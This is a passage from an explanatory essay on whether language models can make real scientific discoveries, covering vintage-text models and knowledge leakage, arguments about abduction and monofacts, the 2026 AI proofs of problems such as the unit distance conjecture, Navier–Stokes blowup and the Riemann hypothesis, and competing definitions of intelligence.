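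Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and no larger successor seems to have appeared since.

### Leaks, hints and small models

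Keeping later facts out of old text is hard. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his presidency. It could also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in through a modern introduction to an old book, or through a document that a library has recorded with the wrong date.

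Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the library's records. For journals and other series, these records sometimes gave the year the series began, so the filter let through volumes published long after 1913.

They also asked several vintage models about historical events and had a modern model mark the answers. Even with lenient marking, no model's answers showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But the models also did poorly on earlier events. With strict marking, talkie correctly described 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM only 6.2%. A model that retains little of its training text will show few leaks on this test, even if the text contains many.

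A tiny leak can also matter if it concerns the discovery being tested. In TypewriterLM's collection, 0.001% is 540,000 tokens, the length of several books. A single chapter on curved spacetime could invalidate a test on general relativity, while several books about twentieth-century elections would do it little harm.

Later knowledge can also enter a vintage model when developers train it to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old texts, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce the answers it preferred. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Its hints of light quanta are therefore hard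 to interpret, because it could have learned a modern way of describing light from those answers even if they never mentioned quanta.

For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This removes most but not all of the modern influence, because Claude wrote questions for the first 1,000 examples and a modern model helped choose which examples to keep.

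The tester's question may also give away part of the answer. If we ask a model why someone in a sealed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, we have already supplied the equivalence principle, and the model only has to explain it. Asking how to reconcile Newton's gravity with the finite speed of light gives away less, but it still reveals which conflict matters.

Readers who know the answer may also read it into vague text. If a model writes 1,000 speculations about light, a few may sound like quantum theory by chance. Testers can guard against this by requiring a numerical prediction. General relativity predicts that the sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the value that follows from Newton's theory. A model that derived the larger figure would have achieved much more than one that merely suggested that gravity might affect light.

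Besides these problems, which make success less convincing, vintage models are small, which makes their failures less informative. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters as talkie and learned from about 58 times as many tokens, so its training took roughly 1,800 times as much computing. Historical text is also limited, and much of it is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

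Even the style of the questions can affect the results. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in 1800s prose, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while that of TypewriterLM, a vintage model, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Some of the gap between vintage and modern models on ordinary tests therefore comes from the wording.

A vintage model's failures could be easier to interpret if researchers compared it with a modern twin, a model of the same design trained on modern text. Levine and colleagues trained a twin for talkie on modern web text, using the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. For a test on general relativity, researchers could check whether the twin can explain the theory after training on text about it. If it can't,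 a model of this size probably couldn't discover the theory either, and the vintage model's failure wouldn't be evidence of a specific inability to make discoveries.

### Whether language models can make the jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that a language model could not have invented general relativity however much old physics it had read. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a distinction between three kinds of inference. If we know that rain wets lawns and that it rained, we can deduce that the lawn is wet. If we see wet lawns after many showers, we can infer by induction that rain wets lawns. If we find the lawn wet one morning and suppose that it rained, we are using abduction, which proposes an explanation for something we have observed. Abduction may also propose a new rule. The argument then runs:

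1. Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because observations gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory.
2. He couldn't have deduced it, because deduction starts from axioms and he first had to find the axioms.
3. He therefore needed abduction, and he achieved it by imagining what a person would feel while falling or accelerating.
4. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have no physical experience with which to imagine such a situation.
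5. So they can't make the jump to new axioms.

To support the first premise, Zahavy points out how well Newton's theory worked. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce.

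But a conflict between theories can also be a sign that one of them needs replacing, even without failed predictions. Zahavy accepts that Einstein was responding to such a conflict, because Newton's gravity acted directly across empty space while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy also accepts that an AI system could plausibly find such contradictions in the scientific literature. So even if the observations contained almost no error to learn from, a system could look for the conflict in the physics texts.

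Zahavy also considers the reply that Einstein was seeking a shorter description that covered inertia and gravity together. He answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, and that Einstein reached it through years of complicated and incorrect equations. A system that preferred short descriptions might have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan. This objection works well against a system that accepts a change only if it immediately makes the theory simpler, but less well against one that develops many theories and compares them once they are finished.

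On the second premise, Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might also have caught an error that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak. On this view, only the choice of assumptions would be beyond the model. But a system could propose many assumptions without deducing them, derive their consequences and keep those that resolve the conflict. Zahavy's case therefore depends on there being too many possible assumptions to search without physical intuition.

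The third and fourth premises are weaker. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but his account of how he made a discovery doesn't show that there was no other way to make it. The fact that most needed explaining, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, had been in books for centuries, as had many descriptions of what falling feels like. Zahavy also says that in mathematics the imagined world would consist of formal systems, not physical sensations. If so, a jump to new axioms doesn't always require a body.

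Zahavy's own example of a test for abduction, the ARC-AGI puzzles, raises another difficulty. A solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Zahavy says that these examples are too few for induction and come without the instructions that deduction would need, so the solver has to make an abductive leap. By that standard, every language model that solves a new ARC puzzle has used abduction. Zahavy replies that the puzzles leave out the physical imagination behind Einstein's idea, but that reply narrows his claim from abduction in general to one way of doing it.

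Some experimental work bears more directly on Zahavy's general claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, introduce a test called Elenchos, in which models have to infer the hidden hypothesis that explains some observed behaviour. As the title suggests, they think models are better at noticing the signs than at finding the cause. Such a weakness would support Zahavy's suspicion, but it wouldn't show that the problem is structural, because larger models or different training might reduce it.

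Zahavy proposes training AI systems in simulated environments where they can act and see what happens, much as a person might imagine cutting a lift's cable. He mentions Genie, a DeepMind model that generates such environments. A system trained this way might well do better, but to show that the simulation was necessary, researchers would have to compare the system with an equally large model trained only on text, testing both on a discovery absent from their training data.

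### Facts seen only once

Zahavy's argument concerns whether a model can make one great discovery. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study how many small discoveries a model can make, and link the number to facts that appear exactly once in its training data. They call these monofacts. If there are *N* training documents with one statement in each, the monofact rate is

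$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{number of statements seen exactly once}}{N}$$

The share of observations whose kind has been seen only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 30 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 30%. If the birdwatcher had seen each recorded species many times, a new one would be unlikely.

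In 2024, Kalai and Vempala used this idea to explain why language models make things up. A well-calibrated model assigns probabilities that match how often things occur. If 30% of future statements will be new, such a model will produce statements absent from its training data about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala assumed that the model can't distinguish which of these new statements are likely to be true. Nearly all the new statements it produces will then be false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

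Under that assumption, discovery is practically impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore assume instead that the data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. They call these the frontier. Each statement on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β, while the remaining unseen statements are almost all false. If γ is the average probability of truth among the frontier statements that a model produces, then

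$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected falsehoods on the frontier}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

If γ is 0.2, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, so the model produces four falsehoods for every discovery. If γ is 0.5, it produces one falsehood per discovery. A model can improve the ratio by making safer guesses, but its discoveries will then be less surprising.

The monofact rate limits the total. Let *D* be the share of a model's statements that are discoveries, and let ρ be the share of its new statements that fall outside the frontier. If we ignore sampling error and assume perfect calibration, the limits are approximately

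$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\hat\mu \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta\,\hat\mu$$

If a model produces 1,000 statements and the monofact rate is 0.3, about 300 of the statements will be new. If ρ is 0.4, 120 of those are arbitrary falsehoods and 180 are on the frontier. If each frontier statement has a 20% chance of being true, the model makes 36 discoveries, and the other 264 new statements are false. Even if all 300 new statements were on the frontier, the expected number of discoveries would be only 60.

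These limits apply to what a model proposes, not to what people believe after testing the proposals. A laboratory that tests all 300 new statements can keep the 36 true ones, and a proof checker can do the same in mathematics at much lower cost. The upper limit is also looser when a model is poorly calibrated. Training with outcome feedback moves a model away from the frequencies in its data by design, so the theory supports much weaker conclusions about such models than about pure imitators.

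Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models to predict the formulas of new materials. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. For each material, the models received its elements, its desired properties and its crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. A training example counted as a monofact if no other example had the same set of elements.

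The researchers used two models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, whose earlier training data ended in mid-2024. They trained copies on sets of the same size but with different shares of monofacts, first on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more that included written reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, these are the shares of new materials it found within 16 attempts:

| Monofacts in the added training data | With crystal structure | Without crystal structure |
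|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

More monofacts led to more discoveries for both models. The trend continued when the researchers fixed the number of different element sets at 5,000 and varied only how many appeared once, so variety alone doesn't explain it. The trend disappeared when they repeated the later training data three or five times, which also made the models with many monofacts less well calibrated.

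The results support the trend better than they support the limit. If monofacts alone determined how much a model could discover, a model trained without them should have found almost nothing, yet gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new materials. It had already learned from an enormous amount of other text, where the researchers couldn't control the monofacts. Some of the discoveries may also have been fairly easy. The version trained only on monofacts still found 13.9% of the materials when given only their elements, so a familiar chemical pattern and 16 guesses were sometimes enough. A formula that is new to a database may also have already appeared in a scientific paper.

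Discoveries and falsehoods rose together, as predicted, in only one of the two settings where discovery was possible, the unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training examples. On the later materials, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were new at every monofact rate, so the share of new answers had little room to increase. Instead, at higher monofact rates, discoveries replaced some of the falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the kinds of material in the database, which the theory doesn't cover. Real discoveries often concern unfamiliar kinds of thing, so this exception limits how far we can apply the predicted tradeoff.

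A second experiment used DNA. The models were given a 200-base sequence and the change in activity that an edit to it had caused in three types of human cell, and had to identify the edit. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. Again, both models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose. The training and test sequences came from the same dataset, which was published after the models' earlier training data ended. The test therefore required finding unseen edits, but didn't involve a later change in the data. Training on DNA alone didn't help with materials, although adding DNA monofacts to materials data generally did.

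These experiments bear on the aggregation view because denoising needs several answers to the same question. When each set of elements appears only once, there are no other answers to combine, yet the models did best in that case. They must have carried something over from one set of elements to another, such as the proportions in which certain kinds of atom combine. This is generalisation, though within a narrow field and with a success rate of about one in four after 16 attempts.

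### Worlds with invented rules

Researchers can test the most capable current models without rebuilding the past if they invent the rules themselves. ARIA, from June 2026, uses simulated worlds of this kind. Suppose a program creates a universe in which the attraction between two bodies falls with distance *r* as

$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^{2.6}}$$

Doubling the distance then makes the force about six times weaker, compared with four times under Newton's law, and increasing it tenfold makes the force about 400 times weaker, compared with 100. A model that only recalls its physics textbooks will give the wrong answer, while one that works out the rule from a few measurements can predict the force at distances it hasn't seen. The program can draw a new exponent for every test, so the model can't rely on having read the answer.

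This solves several problems of the Einstein test. Researchers can create thousands of worlds and measure a success rate, instead of waiting for one historic success. They can give people the same worlds to find out how hard the rules are to discover. They can also allow experiments in only some of the worlds, which would show how much a system gains from choosing its own observations.

How much a success proves depends on what is new about the invented world. Finding an exponent of 2.6 requires only fitting a number to a familiar kind of law. Discovering that bodies attract each other only after they have touched would be harder, because their current positions don't show whether they have touched, and the model would have to think of looking at their history. Even that rule combines familiar ideas, though. Because somebody has to write the rules of an invented world, the concepts needed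 to state them are already in the model's training data, even if the rules aren't. Einstein could take the mathematics of curved space from earlier work, but he had to see for himself that it described gravity. A test of that ability would need worlds whose best explanation isn't the first one a physicist would try, and judges willing to accept a better explanation than the one the designers had in mind.

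## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

The great open problems of mathematics avoid one weakness of invented worlds, because nobody designed them with an answer in mind. In 2026, AI systems settled several that people had failed to settle for decades, and computers have since checked the proofs. These results are the hardest to explain as aggregation, because none of the people the systems learned from had a proof. On one of the problems, most experts believed the wrong answer.

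### A disproof that most experts weren't looking for

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős chose the grid's spacing carefully and reached $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$, where the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where δ stays fixed. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

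Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. If the grid is fine enough to include fifths, moving from any point by (3 + 4*i*)/5 covers a distance of exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². More steps of length 1 give more pairs of points at that distance. The steps come from primes that factor in this number system, as 5 factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and Erdős got more steps by using more primes.

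OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. The Gaussian integers have degree 2, and 5 has two factors there. In a suitable system of degree 1,000, a single prime has 1,000 factors, which combine into an enormous number of steps. Larger systems usually bring costs that cancel the gain, but number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build an endless tower of systems that keeps those costs under control. If *f* is half the degree, the arrangement has at most $A^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12 B^f$ pairs, where *B* is larger than *A*. As *f* grows, the exponent is therefore at least about

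$$\frac{\log B}{\log A} > 1$$

If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, *n* points would have about $n^{1.02}$ pairs.

The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture seems to have had very little human guidance. OpenAI says it gave this general-purpose reasoning model a collection of Erdős problems, without any system for searching through proof strategies. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the model produced the proof in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the write-up.

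*Remarks*, by nine mathematicians, traces most of the ingredients to earlier work. For example, others had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes. A computer-checked version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumes only two published results without proof, both from the theory of these towers. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem.

Sawin, one of the nine, explains why experts had little reason to try that. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and use more and more primes. Every system then gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a larger one would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using many systems of limited degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

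The nine disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Arul Shankar considers its idea original and ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with their expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one, if someone had asked the group to look. Both can be right, because Wood's hypothetical group would have known from the start that a counterexample was worth looking for. Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed: time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, confidence that other number systems could help, and enough knowledge of the towers.

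Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more modest than Shankar. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on the orbit experiments with Vafa, takes a position between theirs. As 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Mullainathan calls the result a real conceptual advance, because the model introduced some small new abstractions and didn't simply try every possibility. But he adds that the model drew together ideas from the mathematical literature rather than making a leap like Einstein's.

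Later work supports Mullainathan. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers. A lucky example would have been unlikely to help with a different problem. But Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two closely related questions about distances, so its reach may be limited.

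The Jacobian conjecture concerns when a system of polynomials can be reversed. A counterexample to it looks more like a product of search. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg says in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* that the counterexample mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials", more than people can easily check.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smoothly can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September, OpenAI released a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settled one of the Millennium Problems.

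People guided the work on Navier–Stokes much more than they guided the unit distance proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's researchers gave groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

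According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So did a rival effort by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to prove blowup for several simpler equations. Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy with a general equation,

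$$N(u) = f$$

where *u* is the flow, *f* is the outside force and *N* stands for the laws of motion. We start with a well-behaved flow and add a fine ripple that makes it more extreme near the moment of blowup but needs only a little extra force. Then we add a finer ripple, and so on without end. Suppose every ripple adds 1 to the top speed and needs a tenth of the force that the previous one needed. The speed grows without limit, while all the forces together come to only 1.11 times the first. Keeping the force smooth is harder, because its ripples also become finer, and they have to weaken fast enough that every rate of change stays finite.

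Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced blowup in this way, but with a force that wasn't smooth. The AI systems supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove blowup with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their approach as one of the expected paths. The two mathematicians used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

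These two results are the clearest cases of AI completing a plan that people had made. Specialists also expected the answer, since Tao wrote in September that most of them thought blowup should be possible with or without a smooth force. The missing steps were too hard for the people who had devised the strategy, but the unit distance result is stronger evidence that a model can choose its own direction.

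### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the primes are distributed. It is equivalent to saying that π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*, always stays close to a certain smooth estimate, Li(*x*):

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

Here *C* is a fixed number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays about this small relative to *x*, however large *x* gets.

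On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, found with Anthropic's Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running four separate computer checks on the proof, none of which found an error.

Alpöge chose the starting point. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October with a result announced by OpenAI, so part of the background to the proof was the work of an AI system.

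The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to work with. Stepanov used functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Mathematicians find such repeated zeros by differentiating, but the whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, or 1,000 links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

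The rest of the proof uses much existing theory. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps 14 components and places the difficulty in one estimate, which depends on the theta lifts and several advanced tools from modern number theory. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of recent work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

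It is too early to say how new the central idea is. Rubinstein's guide, which had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement, still reduces the main estimate to 13 statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean files prove them, but a formal proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. The best evidence of novelty so far is the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

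An earlier result, from August, had a more independent assessment. Claude made progress on a related question about the primes as a by-product of trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". According to TechSpot, he also saw no way for those methods to prove the hypothesis. Three months later, Claude and Alpöge proved it with an approach that started from Stepanov's work.

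If AI systems try hundreds of problems, they may solve a few famous ones that happen to suit AI, and people may then pick those as examples. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of very capable AI. So people didn't choose it as a test only because a system had solved it.

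### Solutions that were already in print

Some solutions announced as new had already been published. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend, Liam Price, had used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333 on a public list of Erdős's problems. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto said it was the second time this had happened to him. Ten days later, the pair posted a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

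Quanta Magazine reports that in January a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through 700 problems marked as open. The model solved four and found forgotten published solutions to nine more. Those nine are useful examples of extraction, and the team reported them as such. Unlabelled cases are dangerous because a model can reproduce the argument from an obscure solution without mentioning the source, and its user may mistake it for a discovery.

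The same problem arises with methods. Wood notes that OpenAI's unit distance paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. She says we would assume a human author didn't know that work, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna about the towers. But the model used a weaker form of their argument and had to do more work as a result. That suggests it wasn't simply copying the best published version, though it may have remembered the papers imperfectly.

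In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Tao said that earlier Erdős solutions reminded him of a clever student who had memorised everything for the test without understanding it deeply. Old solutions and missing citations fit that description. It is much harder to apply to the unit distance proof, because there was no solution to memorise and the model had to identify a method from one field that answered a question in another.

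### Recombination, search and generalisation

Voting can't explain any of the new proofs. On the unit distance problem, a vote would have favoured the conjecture that the model disproved. Three explanations remain: the systems recombined published ideas, searched through many attempts with the help of outcome feedback, or generalised from the mathematics they had learned. They probably did all three. Every proof builds on published work. OpenAI calls its May system a reasoning model, and developers usually train such models with outcome feedback. Somebody or something also had to judge which known ideas might help with an unsolved problem.

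Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure how much a solver has to add to the literature. Suppose we give experts hints until they can complete a proof themselves. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes *k* bits, or yes-or-no choices, and the experts then need time *t*, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because experts without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's construction, and try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He thinks the full list would be fairly short, even allowing for how surprising the first hint was. He guesses that the human proof of a related conjecture about distances, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have needed many more, but admits that he is "speculating wildly".

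His measure gives a rough limit on what blind search can do. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If every 1,000 tokens had tested a different set of hints, they would have covered 130 million sets, or about 27 bits. Specifying three choices from a list of 1,000 techniques takes about 30 bits. A long proof involves far more than three choices, so the agents must have picked promising steps much more often than chance or recognised partial progress and built on it.

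Search takes far fewer attempts when the solver can recognise progress. A solver that can tell when each step is right needs at most 1,000 attempts to get through ten steps with 100 options each, instead of 10²⁰. Sawin's explanation shows that the obvious first experiments on the unit distance problem gave no sign of progress, so the model had to try increasing the degree without one. It may have judged that the idea was worth trying, or it may have persisted through many unpromising ideas, as Bloom suggests. Shankar read the model's reasoning and saw some of both, with the model going quickly through a wide range of ideas and then working methodically once it reached the right one.

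Choosing a technique for a problem nobody has used it on is generalisation, at least in a modest sense, because the data contain the technique and the problem but no example of the two together. A supporter of aggregation could still call this extraction, but only by defining the word so broadly that every proof qualifies. Shalizi left open whether large models could achieve things that individual minds can't, and these proofs are plausible examples. They are also evidence against the narrower claim that the models only retrieve what people wrote.

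### Why 10,000 agents are not a crowd of people

The Navier–Stokes agents were copies of one model, so 10,000 of them had no more information about human mathematics than one did, and any error the model had learned was in every copy. This makes them different from Galton's visitors, who each made a separate guess.

The copies added computation. They could try different approaches at the same time, find errors in one another's work and pass on partial results. They sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 per agent. Even when they compared answers, they had just produced those answers themselves, and no person had ever given them. The process resembles a research institute more than an election. A single copy working for long enough might in principle have reached the same proof, but a single visitor to Galton's fair could not have reproduced the crowd's estimate by looking at the ox for longer.

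People contributed knowledge through the stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and through the researchers' choices. OpenAI also started the project after hearing a false rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, and the rumour encouraged the company to spend several million dollars on an attempt. By Gowers's measure, even the news that a problem can be solved counts as a hint.

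### What developers would have to release

To separate the remaining explanations, we would need to know much more about how the systems reached their proofs:

| Information | What it would help us find out |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including suggestions made along the way | How much of the route people supplied |
| All attempts, including failures, and the computing used | Whether many tries could explain the success |
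| Unedited reasoning, and the documents agents opened | Which published ideas the system used |
| A search of the training data for the key steps | Whether somebody had already written them down |
| The same task given to the model from before reinforcement learning | What outcome feedback contributed |

For the unit distance problem, OpenAI published the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning and the success rate of its models with different amounts of computing. But the newsletter Natural 20 points out that OpenAI didn't disclose the prompts, the number of attempts, the total cost or the model's name. The failures matter because a success rate can be low even when the successes are impressive. In May, for example, a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%.

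OpenAI gave the number of agents, messages and tokens it used for Navier–Stokes, and offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models in their research, and the company "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from that use helped to improve its models. It considers this unlikely and notes that the proofs differ significantly. The question could be settled only by searching the training data, which no one but OpenAI can do.

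Tao (2026) raised concerns about this kind of secrecy on 3 September, before either result appeared. He warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his scenario, in which a company runs the whole search internally and keeps the process from the public. Tao was concerned about mathematics, but a hidden search also prevents outsiders from learning what the system can do.

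For First Proof, mathematicians from a number of universities contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. A model can't have read the solutions, so success rules out simple retrieval. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed correct answers to six of the ten.

That score is hard to interpret. Some prompts contained mathematical advice, and for one problem OpenAI's researchers told the model to try "a BSS barrier type argument", which named the method but left the model to carry it out. GPT-5.2 Pro had also apparently solved some of the problems before the set was published, so they may have been easier than the description suggests. With only ten problems, six successes are compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%.

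Even a perfectly run First Proof would only partly settle whether a model has general intelligence or aggregates what people already know. The method behind an unpublished solution may still be in the training data, and the score doesn't distinguish a model that found the right approach immediately from one that tried thousands. A larger set of problems could tell us more if the testers also controlled the hints. They could first give each model the problem without hints and a fixed number of attempts, then add one hint at a time and record when it succeeds. Developers could run the same test on a model before and after reinforcement learning. If outcome feedback mainly makes models better at carrying out a known plan, training should improve results most when the model has the hints. The trained model should need fewer hints if feedback also teaches models to choose a plan.

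## Whether success across many tasks shows one general ability

A model that needs few hints can choose its own approach in mathematics, but mathematics is only one field. The same models also write software, answer medical questions and plan the movements of robots. They may do all of this with one general ability, or with many separate skills that share a network. Even if we knew which, people would still disagree about whether to call it general intelligence, because the main definitions measure different things.

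### Two definitions that disagree

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can act in and receive rewards from, such as a game. They add up the agent's expected rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

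Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The definition doesn't account for the agent's methods or the computing power it uses. Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to add resource limits to the definition.

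François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For tasks that a system learns to a required standard, a simplified version of his measure is the average of

$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising to the task}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet doesn't count skill itself as intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce a skilled system that generalises hardly at all.

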